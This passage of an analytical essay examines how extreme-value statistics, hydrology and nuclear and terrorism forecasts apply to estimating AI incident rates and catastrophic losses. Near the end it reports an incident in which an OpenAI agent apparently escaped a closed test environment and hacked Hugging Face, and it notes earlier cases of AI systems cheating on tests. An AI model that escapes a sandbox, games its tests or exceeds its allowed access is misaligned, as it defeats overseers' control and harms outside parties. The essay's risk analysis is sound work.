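| 1.2 | $11 billion | $175 billion | 58% higher |

With ξ at 1.2, each member of the pool would need to hold more capital against its share of the largest loss than it would on its own. This assumes the ten insurers' losses are independent, which is optimistic if their customers all use the same few AI models.

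Trout and colleagues worry about this outcome for AI agents. They think incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest losses per incident are growing. They warn that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers do little about the worst cases, and that with a heavy enough tail, each new policy would add more catastrophe risk than its premium could cover. They do not estimate ξ.

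### Do these methods work for AI incidents?

We found no published study that fits an extreme-value distribution to recorded AI losses. The closest work assumes the tail or measures something else.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses the generalized Pareto distribution but does not fit it to AI losses. Its example is an AI-driven robot that takes over picking goods in a warehouse. The model starts with a distribution estimated from older, non-AI machines. With a small probability ε, it replaces the result with a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution that represents an extreme failure. Experts choose both ε and ξ, the parameter that sets how heavy the tail is, and can revise them as data on the robot come in. The structure is sensible, but until those data exist, the estimated size of the worst failure depends on the experts'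 opinion of ξ.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) is even less useful for estimating disasters. Its simulations start from a minimum, most likely and maximum value for each kind of loss. In a scenario about a biased ranking algorithm, for instance, fines and judgments range from $4,000 to $14,000. The method then discards the top and bottom tenths of the simulated results because they are unstable, which leaves a range of about $31,000 to $88,000. That range may help a company budget for routine problems, but the analyst has excluded catastrophes twice, first by choosing a maximum loss and then by discarding the highest results.

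There is also a theoretical argument for heavy tails. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system that jumps to a different state when an underlying variable crosses a critical threshold. Under certain conditions, random fluctuations near the threshold produce heavy-tailed damage. This is a reason to take a positive ξ seriously, but an insurer can't use it to determine whether ξ is 0.4 or 1.2, and Perrier notes the "dearth of empirical data on AI risk".

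#### Grades instead of amounts

The biggest obstacle is that hardly anybody measures the severity of AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's scale stops at 5, so an event that kills a hundred people and one that kills a million could both score a 5, even though differences among the most severe events matter most. A distribution fitted to these scores would show an upper limit on severity because the scale has one, whether or not actual severity does.

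Graded data can still support simpler comparisons. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applied a version of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to MIT's incident data. Harm was most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related incidents. This could help a regulator decide which kinds of harm to examine first. But a concentration index describes only recorded incidents, so it can't be used to estimate a 100-year loss.

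#### Too few large incidents

Even with perfect measurements, there would be few large incidents to fit a model to. Padoan and Rizzelli demonstrate their methods on thirty years of summer temperatures in Milan and thirty years of daily falls in the Dow Jones index, which provide thousands of observations. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues had 75 AIID incidents from more than ten years. Keeping only the most severe tenth would leave seven or eight. If the true ξ were 0.8, an estimate from so few incidents would have a standard error of about 0.65, which would make it close to useless.

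Lowering the threshold would add mostly minor incidents. A graduation ceremony at which an AI system misread names belongs in the count, like a dry year on Orestimba Creek, but its exact severity has no bearing on the size of a disaster. AI incidents also have many causes. Voice scams and faults in widely used models probably have different tails, as floods from snowmelt and rainstorms do, and scams supply far more of the data.

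Reporting also adds bias, because journalists are more likely to notice large losses than small ones. Suppose the true ξ is 0.8 and the chance of a report is proportional to the square root of the loss. The recorded losses would then appear to have a ξ of 1.33, so a risk with a finite mean would look like one with an infinite mean. The bias disappears above the size at which every loss gets reported.

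Forecasters could therefore borrow the idea of a perception threshold and set u at a level where nearly every incident becomes public. This might work for fatal robotaxi crashes in California, which companies must report, but it would work badly for fraud or for faults that companies settle privately. Even very large losses from these can stay secret.

Counting claims instead of faults can also hide the largest losses. If one bad model update causes $5 million of losses at each of 200 firms, an insurer that covers them all has suffered one loss of $1 billion. A list of claims would show 200 losses, each below the $10 million threshold. Hydrologists who use peaks over a threshold must similarly decide whether two high peaks in the same month count as one flood or two, and Bulletin 17C offers no rule for separating them.

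#### No river terraces

Floods have physical limits, because only so much rain and snow can fall on the land that drains into a river. Sometimes there is direct evidence of a limit. Terraces along the North Platte River in Wyoming show no flood above 45,000 cubic feet per second in the past 7,000 years, while the largest flood measured by the river gauge was about 20,000. Evidence like this can rule out the more extreme values of the shape parameter.

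AI losses must also have a limit, such as the total value of everything connected to a system, but it is so far above any loss to date that it hardly constrains ξ. The limit also rises whenever companies connect AI to something new. And researchers can't extend the record of AI incidents to before the technology existed.

That leaves the hydrologists' other remedy, taking the shape of the tail from similar cases. For AI, the most obvious candidates are nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, which have longer records and, like AI incidents, no clear physical limit on their size.

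## How these methods have done on man-made disasters

Nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks are rare and vary enormously in size, and people change what they do after each one. Researchers have still estimated how often both occur and how likely very large ones are, and some of these estimates are now old enough to compare with later events.

### Calculated and observed nuclear accidents

Reactor designers can't wait for meltdowns to happen before estimating how often they will, so they calculate the rate in a *probabilistic safety assessment*. Engineers list everything that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake. They work out the chance that the safety systems then fail too, and add up the chances of all the sequences that end with a damaged reactor core. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the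 assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 starting events and millions of sequences.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared such calculations with history. By then, the world's reactors had operated for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The table uses 15,000 reactor-years and the most cautious of the typical calculated rates.

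| | Calculated rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Actual accidents | Chance of at least the lower actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 3 to 5 | 19% |
| Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 2 to 4 | 1% |

The actual numbers are ranges because the three core meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 can count as one accident or three. Bad luck could explain the core damage figures, but it is a poor explanation for the large releases.

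Because these numbers are so small, Sornette and colleagues also looked at lesser accidents, using a database of 99 events that had each killed somebody or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Events costing over $1 billion were about 100 times as common as the calculations implied. But the calculated curve dated from the 1970s, and safety specialists already accepted that it might underestimate extreme events.

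According to Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, specialists also replied that critics were ignoring the limits of the assessments. Many assessments cover only normal operation, or only accidents that start inside the plant. The usual assessment also treats each reactor separately, while the tsunami at Fukushima hit several at once. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone who has used the result as the total risk. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues point out that governments and companies often do this for lack of anything better.

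Their 2018 paper brought the two sides closer together. Five damaged cores in 15,000 reactor-years is one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000. But that average mixes old reactors with much safer recent ones. To see how the rate changed over time, the researchers used *precursors*, events that would have damaged a core if something else had also gone wrong. Each precursor counts as a fraction of an accident, so ten precursors that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage add up to 0.01 accidents.

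By this measure, the US rate fell about 100-fold after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It is now below one per 10,000 reactor-years, close to the rate engineers calculate. But the two rates agree partly because the probability attached to each precursor comes from the engineers' own models. Those models had also omitted 30% of the significant US precursors that occurred between 2000 and 2010.

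### When to expect another Fukushima

In a 2015 paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette also forecast the costliest accidents. They collected 174 events and converted all the harm into dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Events above $20 million, for which they thought the record was fairly complete, were occurring 0.002 to 0.003 times per reactor per year, or about once a year worldwide.

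Costs after 1980 followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is

P(cost > x) = (20/x)^α, with x in millions of dollars

and α was about 0.55. This corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so the tail is heavier than any in the invented insurance examples and the mean is infinite.

Their main forecast was a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima ($166 billion) within 50 years. It assumed the highest accident rate and an even heavier tail for the largest accidents. The other rows below come from the same model with 388 reactors, but with different input values.

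| Events per reactor-year | α | Years until a 50% chance of another Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.55, falling to 0.4 above $1.1 billion | 50 |
| 0.003 | 0.55 | 85 |
| 0.002 | 0.55 | 130 |
| 0.003 | 0.7 | 330 |

The value of 0.7 in the last row comes from a 2012 estimate by Sornette and colleagues. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette published the final version in 2017 as *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, which gave a range of 60 to 150 years. It's too early to check any of these forecasts. Even if the 50-year figure was right, there was an 87% chance that the first ten years would pass without such an accident.

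The average yearly cost of nuclear accidents depends on how bad an accident the forecaster allows. Wheatley and colleagues put it at $1.5 billion if nothing can cost more than Fukushima, and at $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) called the outlook "dire", though $1.5 billion a year is only about $4 million per reactor. The 2018 paper, which shares two authors with the 2016 one, was more positive because it compared nuclear power with fossil fuels. It assumed a higher cost of $10 million per reactor-year and found that this was several times smaller than the equivalent cost of fossil fuels.

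The researchers also argued that safety reforms had made accidents rarer but the worst ones larger. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of events above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, while the tail became heavier. This is weak evidence that the reforms caused larger disasters. The comparison uses only 44 events before 1980 and 59 after, and the researchers acknowledge that better reporting of small events probably lowered the median. Three years earlier, Sornette and colleagues had found no significant change in the tail, using a smaller database.

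The researchers also claim that some events are *dragon kings*, too large to fit the curve that describes the smaller ones. The four largest releases of radioactivity formed a cluster well above the fitted curve. A statistical test supported treating them as a separate group (p = 0.04), but it used only 15 releases. The evidence for costs was weaker (p around 0.1). If dragon kings are real, something different happens in the largest accidents, such as one failure setting off another, and their potential severity can't be estimated from small accidents, however many there are.

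### Another attack the size of 9/11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) reached the opposite conclusion about the largest terrorist attack. They asked whether the record of smaller attacks gave any reason to expect one as large as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in their data.

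They used 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They removed 9/11 from the data and drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats. They then fitted a tail distribution to the sampled attacks that killed at least ten people, and used it to calculate the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 over the 40 years. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

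| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Power law (Pareto) | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |

The power-law row is easy to check. The model gives each deadly attack a 0.0027% chance of being that large, so 13,274 attacks would include an average of 0.36 that large. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%.

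All four models fitted the data acceptably, and the data weren't enough to identify the right one. Clauset and Woodard summarised the result as 11–35%, but that range covers only the central estimates. Including the confidence intervals widens it to 6–67%. Their main conclusion holds even at 6%, because an event with that probability is not extremely unlikely. They also got a similar answer using only attacks up to 1998, so an analyst could have reached it before 9/11.

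Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested Clauset and Woodard's method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six tests, the method's 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time. Schoenberg (2013), in another discussion of the paper, doubted that attacks were independent and suggested a model with a thinner tail, under which 9/11 might be an outlier after all. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that more flexible models risk fitting noise when there are few large events, and that statisticians have no settled way to choose between tail models that disagree.

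#### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the following decade under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks.

| Deadly attacks per year | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4% to 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% to 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% to 94% |

No terrorist attack killed that many people between 2012 and 2021, though attacks were frequent. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from a research consortium that keeps a different database, gives nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 and nearly 8,500 in 2019, including those that killed nobody. If about 5,000 a year were deadly, the models would have given a 41% to 79% chance of another 9/11, so none of them made a decade without one very unlikely. Uncertainty about the number of future attacks mattered more than the choice of tail.

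White (2013), another discussant, used assassinations of US presidents to show how poorly past frequencies can predict future ones. There had been none before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on those decades would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

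### Cyber losses

The record for cyberattacks is larger but harder to use. In 2012 Sornette and colleagues listed cyber-risks among the technologies whose extreme risks historical statistics can't reliably estimate. In 2016 Wheatley and colleagues, including Sornette, listed cyber-risks among the hazards with plentiful data on losses. Both could be right, because there are thousands of ordinary data breaches to study but very few that approach the worst imaginable case.

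Even the trend in ordinary breaches is unclear. In the counts that Mengesha and colleagues examined, breaches fell at large financial firms but rose across the financial sector, so an insurer could have lowered or raised its estimated rate depending on which count it used.

### Which parts of the estimates lasted

In both the nuclear and terrorism data, the number of events changed much more than the mix of sizes. Deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of Iraq and Afghanistan, yet the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. The rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but the distribution of costs in the 1980s was almost indistinguishable from that of 1990 to 2014. A forecaster could therefore have kept the old size distribution and updated only the rate.

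AI forecasters could try the same approach, using this year's count of moderate incidents and a tail estimated from a longer period. This would work only if the tail stays the same as AI systems gain new abilities, and nobody yet has a long enough record to test that.

Good reporting of large events also helped. An earlier nuclear database had 102 events and the 2015 one had 174, but the estimated rate of events costing over $20 million barely changed. Most events that databases miss are small. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year, and hardly any reach the international scale for nuclear events. Schoenberg similarly thought that few large terrorist attacks were missing from the data. This supports setting a high threshold for AI incidents too, provided companies can't keep the large ones private.

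Unclear definitions can distort the data even when events are well reported. In June 2014, Islamic State killed 670 prisoners in Mosul, which the US State Department called the deadliest attack since 9/11, according to CounterVortex. The group controlled territory and was fighting a war, so another analyst might leave the massacre out of a terrorism database. Schoenberg noted that whether an attack counts as terrorism depends on political perspective. Including or excluding one such event changes the top of the tail because few other events are that large.

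Nuclear accidents were more clearly defined, and the old rates became inaccurate because plants became safer. After Three Mile Island, operators built full control-room simulators for individual plants and used new models to find weaknesses. The historical average of one damaged core per 3,000 reactor-years then overstated the danger at US plants by at least a factor of three. Such improvements make old data less useful, and they don't reach every plant or address every hazard. Japanese reactors would have had a safety record similar to that of American ones without the earthquakes and tsunami that struck them. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attribute 95% of the remaining risk to external causes and calculate that new designs could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

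### A base rate for global catastrophes

Some forecasters have looked to disasters of every kind for a base rate for AI. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour from Wikipedia's lists, and found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 0.02 a year.

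The rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share of the population killed:

catastrophes per year that kill at least a share r ≈ 0.0002 / r

A catastrophe that kills 10% is therefore ten times rarer than one that kills 1%. Its rate is 0.002 a year, or about a 5% chance in 25 years. Because it also kills ten times as many people, the two contribute equally to expected deaths.

This estimate is less solid than its 500 years of data make it seem. A rate of 0.002 a year implies only about one catastrophe that large since 1500, so the 5% depends on extending the curve from smaller ones. The curve also predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of the population, but the lists contain only 0.08 a year, perhaps because historians missed some of the smaller disasters. Steinhardt also found far fewer famines and major wars after about 1960, which may be a lasting improvement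 or a lull.

Steinhardt expected AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% base rate, because AI systems can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate, as pathogens and armies do. Based on the historical count alone, AI would add little, since none of the catastrophes came directly from a new technology. Two-thirds of the resulting 15% therefore comes from Steinhardt's judgement about AI rather than from the historical count.

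### Choosing a reference class for AI

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to get a base rate. Every event belongs to many such sets, which can give very different rates. Philosophers and statisticians call this the *reference-class problem*. Freitas-Groff's survey *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* shows how large the problem is for AI. It uses several classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070.

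| Reference class | What it measures | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
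| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is over 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. More data on asteroids or car recalls would narrow the estimates for those classes but wouldn't show which class AI belongs in.

The estimates within the rows also depend on judgement. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions depends on the prior. Freitas-Groff's prior is equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a safe invention. After n safe inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1), which is 4.5% for ten inventions and 0.5% for a hundred. A forecaster who counts every dangerous pathogen separately will therefore get a lower risk than one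 who counts biotechnology once. The result also depends on the method of averaging. For the species comparison, the arithmetic mean is 6.7% and the geometric mean is 0.5%.

Insurers face a similar problem when they decide how much weight to give a firm's own claims history relative to that of similar firms, but they can check their prices against later claims. Freitas-Groff had to choose the weights by intuition because superhuman AI has never arrived before.

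Critics call the resulting arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks comparing classes is still informative, since some are more plausible than others and the comparison shows what each estimate depends on. Putting the risk below 0.01% requires believing that AI resembles an asteroid, while putting it at several percent requires believing that AI resembles a new dominant species or a uniquely threatening invention.

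## When the rate itself is changing

Most of the formulas so far treat the rate as constant, but the rate of AI incidents is unlikely to be. Deadly terrorist attacks became about twenty times as common in seven years, and nuclear incidents became rarer, but researchers could measure those changes afterwards. Someone forecasting the rate of AI incidents in 2028 has to guess in advance how it will change. Hydrologists have argued for almost twenty years about whether to try to predict such changes for rivers.

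### The dispute over stationarity

A process is *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same over time. A stationary river still has wet and dry years, but a flood above a given size is as likely in 2050 as it was in 1950, so engineers can estimate the chance from old gauge readings. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change had made stationarity unsafe as a "central, default assumption" for planning. The world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, they noted, and the people who plan it have to think decades ahead. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, Milly and colleagues thought climate models should help to make sense of observations but could never replace them.

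Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, replied that a model with changing parameters can be less reliable than a constant one. They reworked three published examples, on the Red River of the North and on creeks in Charlotte and Trenton, and added confidence intervals to the estimates. A changing model has more parameters to estimate from the same short record. The analyst also has to choose the shape of the trend and assume it will hold for the life of the bridge or dam. If the analyst bases that choice only on the data, the extra uncertainty can cancel any gain in accuracy, and a wrong choice can produce results that make no physical sense. Serinaldi and Kilsby would use a changing model only where the analyst has identified a definite mechanism behind the change. Otherwise they would keep the constant model and report its uncertainty honestly.

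Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) illustrate a similar rule in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*. If engineers know how the built-up share of a river's catchment has grown, they should include this in the model, because it reduces uncertainty. Otherwise, they should treat the growth as random and keep the model stationary. A trend in the floods themselves is weaker evidence. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* points out that long records are full of local trends in both directions, so a trend over a few decades may just be part of a slow swing.

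Supporters of models with a changing rate accept that the shape of the trend is partly a guess. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, warn that two kinds of trend can look almost identical over the observed years but give very different forecasts. A straight line and an exponential curve both fit the hackathon team's AIID counts for 2022 to 2024 to within five incidents each year, but by 2030 the line reaches about 560 incidents a year and the curve about 2,300. The 2025 count was closer to the exponential, though one more year of data can't show how long such growth will last.

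Forecasters of AI incidents should probably apply the hydrologists' test to each part of the rate separately. Exposure should vary in the model because companies can measure it and its mechanism is known, since more use creates more opportunities for harm. Nobody has an equally good account of how harm per exposure will change, so a constant value with a wide range is a reasonable default until somebody has direct evidence, such as mandatory crash reports.

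### What a return period can still mean

When the rate is constant, a 100-year flood has an average wait of 100 years, and the expected number of such floods in the next 100 years is one. The chance of one in any period can be calculated from the same figure. When the rate changes, a single figure no longer gives the average wait, the expected number and the chance. Rootzén and Katz examine what each of these measures is still useful for.

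The definition of the *expected waiting time* doesn't change, but its value depends on what happens long after the period of interest. Rootzén and Katz use a hypothetical dike where the typical flood level and its spread both grow by 0.2% of their starting values a year. The highest flood between 2015 and 2064 has a 5% chance of exceeding 11.5 metres. The expected wait for a flood that high is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, even though the danger to a dike that will stand only until 2064 is the same in both cases.

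Another option is the *period with one expected event*, which a forecaster finds by adding up the yearly chances until they reach 1. This is easy to calculate, but the chance of at least one event in that period is always about 63% (1 − e^(−1)). Rootzén and Katz object that engineers usually need a much lower chance of failure, especially when failure would be catastrophic.

They therefore recommend the *chance of failure over a design life*, which requires both a start date and an end date. For the dike, the risk of a flood above 11.5 metres from 2015 to 2064 is 1 in 20. An engineer who assumed that the 2015 climate would continue would have built to only 10.9 metres, while a dike for 2065 to 2114 needs 12.6. Engineers who care about the worst single year can use a stricter version, building to 12.0 metres to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 in every year up to 2064.

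This measure is clear, but estimates of it can still be poor. Rootzén and Katz also analysed 75 years of winter rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia, where the climate has been getting drier. They estimated the daily rainfall with a 5% chance of being exceeded between 2011 and 2060 at 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36 millimetres.

An insurer could use the same measure for AI. In the earlier invented example, losses above $10 million occurred four times a year and ξ was 0.4. If the rate stays constant, the largest loss from 2027 to 2029 has a 5% chance of exceeding about $207 million. If the rate doubles every year from the start of 2027, that figure rises to about $345 million.

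### A rate that grows exponentially

The derivation of the Poisson formula needs only a small change. Cut the period into short slices again, but give each slice the rate that applies at that moment, λ(t). Multiplying the chances of no event in each slice gives e^(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number of events, or the area under the curve of λ(t). So

P(at least one event by time T) = 1 − e^(−Λ(T))

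If the rate grows exponentially, λ(t) = λ₀e^(gt), where λ₀ is today's rate and g is the growth rate. The area under that curve is

Λ(T) = λ₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g

When g is close to zero, this becomes λ₀T, the expected number at a constant rate. When the rate doubles every year, g is ln 2, or 0.693.

Take an AI accident that would happen once in 50 years at today's rate, so λ₀ is 0.02. If the rate doubles every year, the expected number in five years is

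0.02 × (32 − 1)/0.693 ≈ 0.89

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.89), or about 59%. At a constant rate it would be about 10%. Just over half of the expected accidents fall in the fifth year, so the first few years would give little warning.

"50-year event" is now a poor description of this accident. The expected wait is 4.5 years, and the expected number of accidents reaches one after 5.2 years. If the rate stopped growing after three years, the expected wait would rise to 7.9 years, even though the chance of an accident in those three years would still be 18%.

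The table shows the same accident with different growth rates.

| What happens to the rate | Chance within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Stays constant | 2.0% | 10% | 18% |
| Doubles every two years | 2.4% | 24% | 83% |
| Rises 55% a year | 2.5% | 30% | 97% |
| Doubles every year | 2.8% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| Triples every year | 3.6% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

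In the first row, the expected waiting time is infinite because the accident will probably never happen. In the row with yearly doubling, a twofold error in today's rate shifts the forecast by only a year. Over five or ten years, errors in the growth rate matter much more.

### What moves AI rates

Exposure, harm per exposure and the reporting rate can all grow or shrink, and in the exponential formula their values of g add up.

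AI deployment is growing very quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual pace of 8-fold in 2026 when Todd wrote. The AIID's count rose by only 55% in 2025, so recorded incidents per dollar of revenue fell by about two-thirds that year. This doesn't show that AI became safer, because revenue is a rough measure of use and many incidents, including most deepfakes, may not involve these companies' products. But a forecaster who assumed that incidents grow in proportion to revenue would have predicted about three times as many incidents as the AIID recorded in 2025.

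Capability is also improving faster. After METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

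METR measured progress on well-defined tasks rather than harm, so the estimate doesn't translate directly into an incident rate. Better models can make each use safer but can also cause accidents that weaker models couldn't.

New kinds of system bring new kinds of incident. The Hugging Face hack, described in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), required an agent that could escape a closed test environment and reach the internet. New systems can also make total incidents grow at an increasing rate, even if incidents from each kind of system grow at a constant rate. Suppose chatbots cause 100 incidents a year, growing by 20% a year, and agents cause only five, tripling every year. The total grows by 29% in the first year, 40% in the second, 63% in the third and 99% in the fourth. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the early totals would miss this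 acceleration, so fitting a separate trend for each kind of system is better where there are enough incidents. Todd sees the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises.

Safeguards lower the rate. OpenAI's newer models gave bad replies to far fewer of the difficult test conversations about suicide, and Cruise's collisions nearly disappeared when it took its cars off the road. But a safeguard can stop working. In the phases of risk that Abraham and colleagues describe, a harm that controls had contained can become widespread and uncontrolled again.

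Safeguards stop working partly because attackers copy what succeeds and look for ways around whatever blocks them. The AIID's deepfake counts have risen, but they don't separate the effect of attackers learning better methods from the effects of better tools or more press coverage. A forecaster should still be slow to assume that a fall in fraud after a new filter will last.

Reporting rules change how many incidents are recorded without changing how much harm occurs, but forecasters know when new rules begin. New York's reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, so anyone using the state's figures can estimate separate rates for the periods before and after that date.

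### Smooth growth and sudden breaks

An exponential curve describes smooth growth, but some changes are sudden. Even with good measurements, it can be hard to tell a sudden change from smooth growth. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a graph that the new model scored about 8 points higher on a capability index, a gain that used to take about six months.

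If this was a single jump, the models would stay about four months ahead of the old trend. If the pace had doubled for good, they would pull another year ahead every year. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump could explain Anthropic's public models alone, but that the unreleased models METR included rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A forecaster without access to those models could therefore have wrongly assumed a single jump.

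Abraham and colleagues used two statistical methods for data with breaks. Self-driving incidents went through cycles of crisis and recovery, so they fitted a *hidden Markov model*, in which the risk switches between a fixed number of states with set probabilities. In their hypothetical example, a risk in the "rare occurrence" phase has a 65% chance of staying there in the next period and a 30% chance of moving to "rapid expansion". Such a risk would stay rare for about three periods on average. Deepfake incidents rose to a higher level and stayed there, so they used an algorithm that searches for dates when the average level or trend changed.

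Both methods describe breaks in existing data. A hidden Markov model learns its states from the record, so it can't represent a state unlike any that has occurred. The search for changed averages finds a break only after enough later data have come in.

Before July 2026, no AI agent was publicly known to have escaped a test and hacked another company, so no trend fitted to that record could have predicted the Hugging Face hack. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it "unprecedented". The hack looks like less of a break from the past when it is grouped with other cases of AI systems cheating on tests. Cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that the agent had done what its makers asked, but by cheating. AI systems had done that before, so a forecaster could have estimated a rate from earlier cases. That rate would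 have been little help in predicting how soon one of these systems would break into another company.

### How the milestone forecast comes back

To estimate the incident rate for 2030, a forecaster has to assume something about what AI systems will be able to do by then. That assumption is a milestone forecast, and rate forecasts were supposed to reduce the need for milestone forecasts.

In this example, one type of serious accident happens 0.02 times a year with today's agents and would happen 0.5 times a year once agents can work for a month without supervision. Both rates are invented, and the example assumes companies start using such agents as soon as they exist.

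| When month-long agents arrive | Expected accidents in five years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Not within five years | 0.10 | 10% |
| After four years | 0.58 | 44% |
| After one year | 2.02 | 87% |

A forecaster who considers these three cases equally likely gets a 47% chance. More data on accidents with today's agents would hardly change that figure, because it depends mostly on the arrival date and on the rate that follows.

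Perrier's model of threshold crossings is an extreme version of this, because losses are zero until a variable such as computing power or a system's autonomy reaches the threshold. The chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. Perrier assumes this link between losses and the threshold rather than deriving it from data, and real AI systems already cause harm at every level of capability. But if any kind of disaster works like this, counts of smaller incidents can't replace a capability forecast.

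Capability forecasts are also an unreliable input. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A forecaster who used either view would have needed to revise the rate model in November.

The acceleration may also feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress:

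1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. AI is speeding up mainly the algorithms, so these must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so researchers must be getting 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

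Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally. As models improve, they could speed up research further, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

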